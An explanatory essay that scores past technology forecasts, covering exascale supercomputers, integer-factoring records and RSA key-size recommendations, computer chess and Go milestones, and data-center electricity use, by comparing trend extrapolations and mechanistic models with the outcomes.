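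A model built on power would also have needed to predict how fast efficiency would improve. Going from Roadrunner to an exaflop in 20 megawatts takes 6.8 doublings of efficiency. Doubling every 18 months gives a date of late 2018, close to the popular forecast, while doubling every two years gives early 2022, within months of Frontier. The actual doubling time was two years, but in 2008 a forecaster could have defended either figure. As with Moore's 1975 model, much of the forecast came from extrapolating one of the model's components.

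The power limit also became a design target. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, a 2010 paper, assumed a machine that would cost under $200 million, use less than 20 megawatts and arrive in 2018. Frontier arrived four years late and cost roughly $600 million, but it nearly met the power limit. Its builders had put that limit ahead of schedule and budget, which a forecaster could not have known from past speeds alone.

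By the early 2010s, forecasters had mostly moved to later dates for exascale machines. Horst Simon, a TOP500 editor, correctly predicted the delay in a talk titled "Why we need Exascale and why we won't get there by 2020," which *Re-evaluating scaling methods for distributed parallel systems* (2020) cites. CRESTA (2014), a European research project on exascale software, correctly expected the machines in the early 2020s.

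The most precise successful forecast came from *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development* (Lim, Anderson and Shott, 2014), published in a March 2015 journal issue. It used data envelopment analysis, which compares each machine with the best combinations of the others instead of fitting a curve to the fastest machine alone. A slower machine can therefore still count as advanced if it gets more speed out of the resources it uses. The machines that no combination can beat form a frontier, and the method measures how fast that frontier moves. Lim and colleagues did this separately for three types of machine. They forecast an exaflop between early 2021 and late 2022, from either a hybrid machine, which combines ordinary processors with accelerators such as GPUs, or one built from chips with very many simple cores. The supercomputer Frontier, a hybrid, reached an exaflop within that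 window.

Lim and colleagues did better than the 2008 extrapolation partly because they were forecasting six years later, with more data. A fairer comparison is a line extended from ASCI Red in 1997 through the leading machine of June 2014. That line reaches an exaflop at about the start of 2020, a little over two years early, while the forecast by Lim and colleagues was right to within a year or so. Taking trade-offs into account seems to have helped them, because a record-breaking machine that draws far more power than its predecessor counts as full progress on a chart of speed but only partial progress by their measure. This is only one success, though, and the date also depended on when a few governments chose to pay for the machines.

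## Records in factoring large numbers

Records in factoring, which means splitting a whole number into primes, depend on both hardware and the mathematical method, whereas supercomputer records depend almost entirely on hardware. Factoring records matter because of RSA, a widely used form of encryption. An RSA key contains a large number that its owner made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who finds those primes can read the owner's messages and forge the owner's signature. Some secrets have to last for decades, so engineers choosing a key size must forecast how large a number people will be able to factor.

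Factoring records are unusually easy to score because anyone can check a result with a single division, as Scientific American points out, and the size of the number is exact. RSA Laboratories also published a list of challenge numbers in advance, so record-setters could not pick easy ones. Most of the names give the length in decimal digits, as in RSA-250, but a few give it in bits, as in RSA-896, which has 270 digits. The main weakness of the series is that it includes only results that people choose to publish.

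### Forty quadrillion years

In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Schneier (1995), in *Factoring*, cites this as one of several estimates that proved far too cautious. In 1994 volunteers factored RSA-129, a challenge number also from 1977, in eight months using idle time on about 1,600 computers.

Later progress does not explain most of Rivest's error. Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Bell Laboratories, writing in RSA Laboratories' *CryptoBytes* (1995), measured work in MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a computer that executes a million instructions a second. Factoring a 45-digit number took about 0.001 MIPS-years in 1974. With the method of the time, a 129-digit number would have needed 600 billion times as much work, or 600 million MIPS-years. Even a computer running at only a million instructions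 a second would therefore have finished in 600 million years, not Rivest's 40 quadrillion.

Factoring RSA-129 actually took 5,000 MIPS-years. In 20 years, better methods had halved the work 17 times, a cut of about 120,000-fold, while the computing power used for a record had doubled 22 times. Other experts had missed such progress too. In 1967 John Brillhart and John Selfridge expected "nothing but frustration" from attempts on numbers of 25 or more digits, but by 1970 Brillhart and a colleague had factored one with 39. Odlyzko found that past estimates had all been too low, mainly because nobody had foreseen the new methods.

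### Where Brent's line comes from

Modern methods look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number N. When N is 1,649, dividing 41² by N leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves 114, the squares 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, so 1,649 divides (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), which is 34 × 194. The largest common factor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97.

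For a large N, computers collect millions of remainders that, like 32 and 200, have only small prime factors. They then solve a huge system of equations to find a combination whose product is a square. Collecting remainders is most of the work, and it divides easily among many machines. The number field sieve, which has set the records since 1996, is faster than earlier methods because it tests smaller numbers, which more often have only small factors. Its running time is roughly proportional to

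exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

Suppose that the amount of work people can afford grows exponentially. Its logarithm then rises in a straight line with the year Y, so for the largest number they can factor,

1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) = a + bY.

For a number N with D digits, ln N is about 2.3D. The factor (ln ln N)^(2/3) rises only from 3.25 at 155 digits to 3.51 at 309. If it is treated as a constant, the cube root of D must rise linearly with the year.

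Brent (2000), in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, fitted such a line to records from 20 digits in 1964 to 155 digits in 1999:

D^(1/3) = (Y − 1928.6) ÷ 13.24.

The derivation gives only the shape of the curve, and the slope is estimated from the records. The shape is also slightly doubtful, because most of those records were set with older methods. For the quadratic sieve, which was used to factor RSA-129, the same derivation implies that the square root of D, rather than the cube root, grows linearly with time.

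Brent's paper also contains a mechanistic forecast. If computing power doubled every 18 months and methods stopped improving, records would grow by three or four digits a year. The fitted line implied six or seven. To match it, effective computing power, counting gains from better methods, would have to double about every ten months. Brent thought another round of improvements like the recent ones was unlikely, though hard to rule out, and offered the extrapolation "for what it is worth."

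### How the line did

The table compares the line with later records. The last column applies Brent's mechanistic assumptions. It starts from RSA-155 in August 1999, doubles the feasible amount of computation every 18 months, and leaves the sieve's running time unchanged.

| Digits | Bits | Factored | Brent's line | Hardware growth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 663 | May 2005 | January 2006 | 2011 |
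| 232 | 768 | December 2009 | December 2009 | 2018 |
| 240 | 795 | November 2019 | November 2010 | 2020 |
| 250 | 829 | February 2020 | January 2012 | 2022 |
| 260 | 862 | September 2026 | February 2013 | 2024 |
| 270 | 896 | September 2026 | March 2014 | 2026 |
| 309 | 1,024 | Not by December 2026 | February 2018 | 2033 |

Brent's line forecast factoring records very accurately for ten years. The 200-digit record came eight months earlier than the line predicted, and the 232-digit record came almost exactly on time. In 2006, *Architecture of a Quantum Multicomputer Optimized for Shor's Factoring Algorithm* described progress as on track for 768 bits by 2010 and 1,024 by 2018, the same dates Brent's line gives.

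The record then went unbroken for ten years. The 250-digit number was eight years late, the 260-digit number more than thirteen and the 270-digit number more than twelve. By the sieve's formula, the work needed for the record number doubled about every ten months from 1999 to 2009 and about every four years from 2009 to early 2020, which is a clear structural break.

By September 2026 the trend line had reached 407 digits, while the record was 270. Factoring a 407-digit number would take about 60,000 times as much work as the record did, so the trend forecast was too high by 16 doublings of work. The no-change forecast of 155 digits was too low by 18 doublings. Measured in digits, the no-change forecast was closer, with an error of 115 digits compared with 137 for the trend.

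The hardware-only forecast put the 232-digit record nearly nine years too late, but it was within a few months for the 270-digit one. That accuracy was partly luck, because computing power per dollar grew more slowly than Brent assumed, and better software and a switch to GPUs made up the difference. Still, anyone comparing the two forecasts in 2009 would have chosen the trend line, which was badly wrong about the next seventeen years.

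A forecaster without the theory could have done much worse. In the thread *Factoring* (1995), Schneier observed that the length of the numbers people could factor doubled every decade. That was a fair description of the previous thirty years, but extending it from RSA-129 gives about 1,200 digits by September 2026. Someone replied that the trend could not continue because the difficulty of factoring still rose too steeply with length.

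### Forecasts for choosing a key

In 1995, Odlyzko had estimated how much computing power people might use for factoring. By 2004, a few people working in secret at one organization might have 100 million MIPS-years available, and an open project might have 2 billion. With the sieve as it stood in 1995, factoring a 768-bit number would take about 200 million MIPS-years, and a 1,024-bit number about 300 billion. But Odlyzko thought it unwise to assume that methods would stop improving. If they improved as fast as hardware, even the secret group could factor a 1,024-bit number in 2004 and a 1,500-bit number in 2014.

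The public record in 2014 was still 768 bits. Odlyzko had warned readers not to treat the projections as firm forecasts. *2048-bit RSA keys* (Odlyzko, 2010) noted that even the most conservative projection had 768-bit numbers being factored by about 2004, five years too early. In the fifteen years after the projections, there had been "practically no progress in algorithms," and record-setters had used less computing power than projected.

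In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001), Lenstra and Verheul turned similar assumptions into a formula for recommended key sizes. They assumed that computing power per dollar would double every 18 months, that attackers' budgets would double every ten years, and that better methods would halve the work of factoring every 18 months. Together, these assumptions double an attacker's effective computing power about every eight months. They also set the required level of security well above what anyone was publicly able to break. They therefore recommended keys of 1,369 bits for 2010 and 1,881 bits for 2020, when the factoring records were 768 and 829 bits.

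Lenstra and Verheul were recommending keys that an attacker should not be able to break, and those figures would be terrible as forecasts of records. It made sense for them to assume faster progress in methods than they really expected, because a key that is too short can expose every message it protected, while a longer one takes only a little more computing time. A fair test of their model is whether anyone has broken a recommended key, and nobody has publicly done so.

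Brent made a similar judgment about safety alongside the fitted line, writing that 1,024-bit keys should remain secure for at least fifteen years unless someone found a completely new method or built a practical quantum computer. So far as the public record shows, he was correct, and the keys have remained secure for more than a decade beyond those fifteen years.

### Why the records slowed

One explanation is that mathematicians stopped finding much better methods. Between the 1970s and the early 1990s, they moved from the continued fraction method to the quadratic sieve and then to the number field sieve. The leading terms of the running time have not changed since. Thome (2024), in *Large-scale computations for PKC*, gives the same exponent and constant that Odlyzko gave in 1995. *Smooth Subsum Search* (2023) attributes recent records mostly to better implementations and hardware.

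Implementations did improve after 1995. The 250-digit record took about 2,700 core-years, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). If each core ran at very roughly 10,000 MIPS, that is 27 million MIPS-years. Scaling up Odlyzko's estimates for the 1995 version of the sieve to 250 digits gives about 1.2 billion, so software and refinements to the method had cut the computation needed by a factor of around 40. That is five or six doublings in 25 years, compared with 17 in the 20 years before 1994.

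People were putting little effort into factoring records. Odlyzko had imagined an open project in 2014 with at least 100 billion MIPS-years, nearly 4,000 times what the 2020 team used. There was less reason to try by 2020, because RSA Laboratories had ended its challenge in 2007 and the recommended minimum for keys was 2,048 bits, so an 829-bit record threatened hardly anyone. Nadia Heninger, a member of the 2020 team, told SciTechDaily that regular records were still necessary for updating key-size recommendations.

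The records of September 2026 are good evidence that effort mattered. The 250-digit record had stood for six and a half years when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 on September 3 with its coding agent, Devin. On September 19, Weis (2026) announced in *RSA-896* a 270-digit factorization done with Anthropic's Claude. Both adapted the open-source program CADO-NFS to run on GPUs, as Januszewski and Heinrichs (2026) describe in *CUDA-MPQS*.

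Neither the RSA-260 record nor the RSA-896 record needed a new factoring method. According to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), factoring RSA-260 took 13.5 GPU-years, worth about $400,000, and about three weeks from the first prompt to the factors. The paper credits AI with engineering work such as porting and tuning the software, which went perhaps four to eight times faster than usual. RSA-896 took about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). By the sieve's formula, it should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, or 35 GPU-years, so the second record was about as hard as expected.

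Moving to GPUs made a large difference. By the formula, RSA-260 would have taken about 7,000 core-years on the processors used for the 2020 record, so each GPU did the work of roughly 500 cores. Nobody had been willing to rewrite a complicated program for a result with little practical use. Coding agents made the rewriting much less work, and the GPUs described in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) would otherwise have been idle.

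More effort could also have produced a 1,024-bit record. By the formula, it would be about 30 times as hard as RSA-896, taking 900 GPU-years and costing about $27 million at the price of the RSA-260 run, which a large company could afford. Catching up with Brent's line would mean factoring a 407-digit number, which would take nearly two million GPU-years and cost more than $50 billion. Lack of effort therefore explains only part of the shortfall, and the rest is because no better method was found.

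AI may yet supply a faster method. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026 agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys, though 2,048-bit keys remained secure. Later that month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, citing several sources, said that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found a method whose running time grows only as a power of the number of digits. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) says the rumor probably came from six AI-generated Google papers, which proved the existing sieve's running time without unproven assumptions but did not make the sieve faster. On December 1 the public record was still 896 bits, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026). A method like the rumored one would make both Brent's line and the sieve's formula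 useless for forecasting the next record.

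## Computer chess and Go

Chess and Go programs, like factoring programs, improve through both faster hardware and better methods. But most people who made forecasts about these games tried to predict the year when a machine would first beat the best human player. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. Simon had delivered the paper as a speech in November 1957.

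In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI researcher John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. As Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet*, Levy bet £500 that none would, and the party's host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, one of the best programs of the time, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*.

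The museum's *Endgame* describes a 1984 panel of experts who still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top human player. In January 1988 a reporter asked Garry Kasparov, then world champion, whether a computer would beat any grandmaster before 2000. "No way," Kasparov replied, but Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. Compute! (February 1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery expected a computer to be champion within four years. The AI researchers' forecasts had been too early, the opposite of Kasparov's error.

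### From search depth to rating

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 500 gives 95%. An average tournament player has a rating of about 1,500.

Most strong chess programs of the 1980s relied on search. A program examines its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on, then scores the positions at the end. Chess programmers call each step a ply. A typical position has about 38 legal moves, but a program can skip any line it has already found to be worse than another, so searching one ply deeper takes only about six times as much work. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reported that programs had gained about 200 rating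 points per ply. A sixfold increase in speed is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 77 points.

Hsu and colleagues built Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second and had a rating of about 2,600. Three of them then joined IBM, where they were designing a successor to search a billion positions a second. That is 10.4 doublings of speed, worth about 800 rating points, so they projected a rating of 3,400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. They expected the new machine, with other improvements, to beat the champion "perhaps as soon as 1992."

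Pierre Nolot, a French chess commentator, pointed out that a 500-point lead meant the machine would crush Kasparov, but the article predicted only that speed alone would make it a serious challenger. Alliot (1990) translated this objection in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, an online discussion. Feng-hsiung Hsu replied there that the 3,400 figure came from "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

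Hsu had good reason for caution. In the 1970s Ken Thompson of Bell Labs had made versions of the program Belle play one another at different search depths, which isolated the effect of searching further. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that each extra ply added about 200 rating points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, but less above that. Later programs show the same pattern. Houdini 3, from 2013, gained about 300 points from a doubling at 2,000 positions per move, but only 79 from a doubling at two million.

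The record of the best machines seemed to show a steady gain of 200 rating points per ply well above 2,000, but Grace objects that this would leave almost no room for gains from better software, which clearly occurred. Berliner (1990), who led the rival Hitech project, wrote that Hitech had risen from 2,150 to 2,413 in five years on hardware that was no faster. The historical slope therefore overstates the effect of speed, because some of the gains came from better programming.

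### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ (Friedel 2026, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*). It searched 200 million positions a second, or 8.1 doublings of Deep Thought's speed. At 77 rating points per doubling, Deep Blue should have been about 320 points stronger than Kasparov and scored 5.2 out of six. Its actual score corresponds to a lead of about 60 points. Six games are too few to rate any player precisely, but Kasparov had also beaten an earlier version 4–2 in 1996. By the team's formula, 11 million positions a second would have been enough to match him.

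The 1992 date was wrong because the machine was late, not because the team overestimated the value of speed, since it had allowed a 500-point margin for that. Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, show that work on the new chip was fully under way only from 1992 and that the first version came out in 1995.

Ray Kurzweil made a simpler forecast in a book written between 1986 and 1989. According to *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time* (2002), computers were gaining about 45 rating points a year while the best human rating hardly changed, so he projected that the two ratings would cross in 1998. His forecast was one year too late. This method doesn't require estimating how many points each doubling of computing power adds, because the yearly gain already includes improvements in both hardware and software.

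One good result could be luck, so the table repeats the method at three dates. The line in each row runs from 1966, when a program first reached the level of an average tournament player, to a later milestone from Hsu and colleagues. The target is a rating of 2,900, roughly Kasparov's record on the US scale.

| Last data point | Best machine's rating | Points gained per year since 1966 | Line reaches 2,900 |
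|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 2,000 | 38 | 2002 |
| 1983 | 2,200 | 41 | 2000 |
| 1990 | 2,552 | 44 | 1998 |

All three dates are within five years of Deep Blue's win. The 1984 panel could not agree on whether such a win would ever happen, while extending the trend in a straight line at the time would have given a date of about 2000. The target was chosen partly in hindsight, since nobody in 1979 knew how strong Kasparov would become, but a lower target would have moved the dates only a few years earlier.

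Computer chess ratings rose in a straight line because Elo is already a kind of logarithmic scale. Hardware speed grew exponentially, each doubling added only slightly fewer points than the last, and programmers kept adding more. Moravec's *Robot* (1998) shows ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, or 46 points a year. For Simon and Newell's forecast to come true, ratings would have had to rise about 190 points a year, but they could hardly have known that, because programs had barely begun to play whole games.

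A match win is also easier to achieve than a higher rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that on the Swedish list, which tests programs on ordinary computers, the best machine did not pass the best human until 2006. By that measure, Kurzweil's prediction was eight years too early.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A player typically has 200 or more possible moves, and it is hard to tell who is ahead because that depends on which stones will survive. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, said that computers might need a hundred years or more to beat humans, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*.

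Ten years later, Hsu disagreed in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007). He forecast that the method that had worked for chess could produce a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years. He used a mechanistic model, estimating that better chips would be 100 times as fast as Deep Blue, that combining 480 of them would give another factor of 100, and that Moore's law would give a third factor of 100. Together these would make the machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, enough to search Go as deeply as Deep Blue had searched chess.

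Go programmers had meanwhile found another method, Monte Carlo tree search, which the best programs used from 2006. It judges a move by playing random games from the resulting position to the end and counting the wins. The program spends more time on the moves that win more often. This method doesn't need a formula for who is ahead, and writing that formula had been the hardest part of programming Go.

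Grace found that programs then improved by about one dan a year on a popular Go server. A dan is a rank of playing strength, and a difference of one dan is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game. Handicaps in games against professionals give another measure of progress:

| Date | Program that beat a professional | Handicap stones |
|---|---|---|
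| August 2008 | MoGo | 9 |
| March 2012 | Zen | 4 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | 4 |

From 2008 to 2012 the handicap fell by 1.4 stones a year, which would have brought it to zero in early 2015. If the best players were about one stone stronger than these opponents, at that rate a program would have beaten them in late 2015. Adding the 2014 game lowers the rate to 0.9 stones a year and moves the date to late 2019. These are single games, and computer-go.info, which lists human–computer matches, includes a warning against reading too much into them. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated progress in 2011 and also expected programs to overtake humans in about four years.

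Specialists in 2014 could see that progress in computer Go had slowed. In *Go-bot, Go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" and gave no date. That same year, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, suggested it would take about ten years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had just essentially solved a form of poker, said it would take five years at most. At a meeting around that time, experts on AI for games generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

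Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, as Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced in *AlphaGo*. Fan was well below the top professionals, so the better date for testing the forecasts is March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. The trend line through 2012 was a few months early, and the one through 2014 was more than three years late. Coulom's estimate was eight years late, but the win came within Bowling's upper limit.

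Hsu was right about the date too, but wrong about the method. His plan called for examining a million times more positions than Deep Blue had, but AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer. It used neural networks to suggest good moves and estimate who was winning, and trained them on human games and on games it played against itself.

### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

In *Nature*, DeepMind rated AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware and compared it with Crazy Stone. The version with 176 GPUs played Fan Hui.

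| Program | Processors | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The match version of AlphaGo was rated about 1,210 points above Crazy Stone. One dan is roughly 230 points on this scale, so AlphaGo was about five dan ahead, a gain that would have taken about five years at the old rate of improvement.

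More hardware would have closed some of that gap. Grace estimates that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 points, and less at higher levels. Increasing Crazy Stone's processors from 32 to 1,202, or 5.2 doublings, would have raised its rating to about 2,450 at best. AlphaGo would still have been 690 points ahead, equivalent to three years of progress. This calculation leaves out AlphaGo's GPUs, which were of little use to the older programs.

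The split between hardware and method is somewhat artificial, though. With one GPU, AlphaGo was only about one dan better than Crazy Stone. With eight, it gained another 700 rating points, but going from eight to 280 added fewer than 300. *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) similarly observes that exponential growth in AlphaGo's hardware brought roughly linear gains in rating, or less. Neural networks therefore needed a certain amount of hardware before they were much better than programs that relied on random games, and that hardware would have been very expensive ten years earlier.

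AlphaGo also had a team of 15 to 20 people. Individuals, pairs and university groups had written most earlier Go programs, so the old trend in Go reflected what small teams could do. It included no project comparable to Deep Blue, whereas the chess record had long included supercomputers and custom machines.

Small teams were also starting to use neural networks. Facebook's program darkforest gained two or three dan within months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached seven dan in January 2016. A few months after the Lee match, Zen beat a professional with a two-stone handicap. According to Uberdude in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, this was a first for a program on sale to the public. At one stone a year, Zen would have caught up with that professional in mid-2018. This also suggests AlphaGo was two or three years ahead, though by then Zen's programmers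 could read DeepMind's paper.

A lead of two or three years could just mean that a large company had entered the field with more money. Later results are stronger evidence of a structural break. DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee about 600 points above the one that beat Fan, a gain of 2.6 dan in five months, compared with less than half a dan on the old trend. Ratings from games between similar programs tend to exaggerate such gains. But in October 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, running on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, had beaten the Lee version, which used 48 such chips, by 100 games to 0. Extra hardware during play cannot explain that result, though training AlphaGo Zero took a great deal of computing.

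Chess had no comparable jump in this period. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best program's rating on the Swedish list never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and the largest jump it noted was four years' worth. In Go, the break in the trend changed the date of the first win over a top player by only a few years, because programs were already within about four stones of professionals. The break mattered much more for forecasts of how strong programs would be after that win.

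## Electricity use of data centers

Two main trends affect the electricity use of computing in opposite directions. People want more computing every year, but each computation takes less energy. If demand grows by 25% a year and energy per computation falls by 20%, electricity use stays flat, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. If energy per computation instead falls by only 10% a year, electricity use more than triples in ten years. Small errors in forecasting either trend can therefore lead to a large error in the total.

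### Half of the electric grid

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and all computing about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that "half of the electric grid" would power the digital economy within a decade. The Greening Earth Society, a coal-industry group, had published the report the article was based on. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins 1999) reproduces the article and the argument that followed.

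Mills had estimated current use by counting devices and multiplying by their power and hours of use. This method is sound, but his inputs were wrong. He assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002) put the figure at about 200 watts. He also assumed 1,000 watts for every router, but measurements showed that the vast majority drew 40 watts or less. Jonathan Koomey of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory calculated in *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* (2000) that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of US electricity, even counting the electricity used to manufacture it. National statistics also supported a lower estimate than Mills's. Growth in electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year as the internet spread.

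Huber and Mills forecast in Forbes that computing would use half of the grid's electricity. Spending on computers was rising very fast, and they expected electricity use to keep pace, but they did not base the forecast on a count of devices. Koomey and colleagues calculated that, if total US demand grew as the government projected, the forecast required computing to use 4.5 times as much electricity by 2010 while all other uses combined fell by about a third. Reports from five investment banks cited the Forbes numbers.

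Data centers used about 2% of US electricity in 2010 (Koomey (2011), *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*). All computing, including personal devices, used only about 6% of the world's electricity even in 2024 (Koomey (2026), *New report out today*).

### Counting servers

A bottom-up model builds the total from the equipment. The modeler starts with sales of servers, the computers that fill data centers, and uses their typical lifetime to work out how many are running. The average power of each one is

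average power = busy power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization),

where utilization is the share of the server's capacity in use, averaged over the year. The modeler then adds storage and network equipment. The last step is to multiply by the power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the whole building's electricity use to that of its computing equipment, which accounts for cooling and electrical losses.

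The table applies this to an invented data center before and after an upgrade.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Relative speed of each server | 1 | 2 |
| Utilization | 10% | 25% |
| Busy power per server (watts) | 400 | 400 |
| Idle power per server (watts) | 200 | 160 |
| Average power per server (watts) | 220 | 220 |
| All servers (kilowatts) | 220 | 286 |
| Storage and network (kilowatts) | 40 | 60 |
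| PUE | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Total power (kilowatts) | 520 | 554 |
| Computing output (servers × speed × utilization) | 100 | 650 |

Output rises 6.5-fold, while electricity use rises by about 6%. Much of the gain comes from keeping the servers busier. An idle server in the first column draws half as much power as a busy one, so giving it more work adds little to electricity use. Operators can keep servers busier by running many customers' programs on one machine, as cloud computing companies do.

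Some of these savings can't continue indefinitely. PUE can't fall below 1, and raising utilization from 25% to 100% would improve efficiency by at most another factor of four. Faster chips can keep increasing output, but a forecaster who extrapolates the whole efficiency trend also assumes that the one-time gains from PUE and utilization will continue.

The example's results match what *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet and colleagues, 2020) found for the whole world. From 2010 to 2018, the number of compute instances (separate workloads running on servers) rose by about 550%, while electricity use rose by 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours). According to a passage from the study quoted by IFLScience, a typical server's electricity use per computation fell by a factor of four, largely because processors became more efficient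 and drew less power when idle. Instances vary in how much work they do, so 550% is only a rough measure of how much output grew.

### Forecasts before the AI boom

US data centers more than doubled their electricity use between 2000 and 2006, and Congress asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study it. The resulting *Report to Congress on Server and Data Center Energy Efficiency* (Brown, Masanet and colleagues, 2007) used a bottom-up model to estimate consumption at 61 TWh in 2006. It projected 125 TWh for 2011 if past trends continued, or 107 TWh after allowing for efficiency gains already under way.

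The actual figure was about 68 TWh, judging from a later Berkeley study that Koomey summarizes in *Surprise!*. The study estimated 70 TWh for 2014, after growth of only 4% in four years. A no-change forecast from 2006 would have been much closer than either projection. Koomey's 2011 study, excerpted in Green Economy Post, attributes the shortfall mainly to fewer servers than predicted, rather than to the efficiency improvements that the EPA report had discussed. The recession was a large part of the reason, according to Datamation's *Data Centers Use Less Power Than Expected* (2011). The engineering calculation was reasonable, but it relied on a forecast of server numbers made during a boom.

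The later Berkeley study, from 2016, was more accurate. It forecast that electricity use would grow only 4% from 2014 to 2020, to 73 TWh, and actual use was roughly 80 TWh. A version of the model in which efficiency stopped improving forecast 170 TWh for 2020.

Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler of Huawei published a very different forecast in 2015. They started from data centers' worldwide electricity use in 2010 and extrapolated it using growth in data traffic and an assumed yearly improvement in efficiency. An improvement of 15% a year gave 345 TWh for 2020, 10% gave 660 TWh, and 5% gave 1,200 TWh. All three totals imply that demand would grow by about 25% a year. At that rate, electricity per unit of traffic would have had to fall by about 19% a year, more than even the most optimistic case assumed, to produce the near-flat total that Masanet and colleagues found.

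Andrae's later work shows how sensitive the method is to the assumed rate of efficiency improvement. With traffic growing 25% a year, a 2019 paper projected electricity use of 163 TWh in 2030 if efficiency improved by 22% a year and 1,393 TWh if it improved by 14%.

*Sources of data center energy estimates*, by Mytton and Ashtine, reviewed 258 estimates from 46 publications and found that extrapolations usually started from someone else's bottom-up figure, then diverged quickly from the bottom-up forecasts. It also traced how Andrae and Edler adapted scenarios from a 2013 paper that tied electricity use to network traffic, and how The Shift Project, a French think tank, reused their method in a 2019 report that many news outlets cited. By then, several studies had found that traffic and electricity use were no longer rising together.

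The table scores the main forecasts, including the projection by Masanet and colleagues for 2023.

| Forecast | Method | Place and year | Forecast (TWh) | Later estimate (TWh) | Log error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, past trends | Extrapolation | US, 2011 | 125 | 68 | +0.9 |
| Brown and colleagues, with efficiency gains | Bottom-up | US, 2011 | 107 | 68 | +0.7 |
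| Andrae and Edler, middle case | Extrapolation | World, 2020 | 660 | 210–260 | +1.3 to +1.7 |
| Andrae and Edler, best case | Extrapolation | World, 2020 | 345 | 210–260 | +0.4 to +0.7 |
| Berkeley study, 2016 | Bottom-up | US, 2020 | 73 | 80 | −0.1 |
| Masanet and colleagues | Bottom-up | World, 2023 | 210 | 370 | −0.8 |

In 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centers had used 415 TWh in 2024 and that their electricity use had grown by about 12% a year for five years. The higher figure for 2020 and the figure for 2023 are calculated backward from that estimate. The IEA's figures for earlier years are higher than those of Masanet and colleagues, so part of the last error comes from differing estimates of past electricity use.

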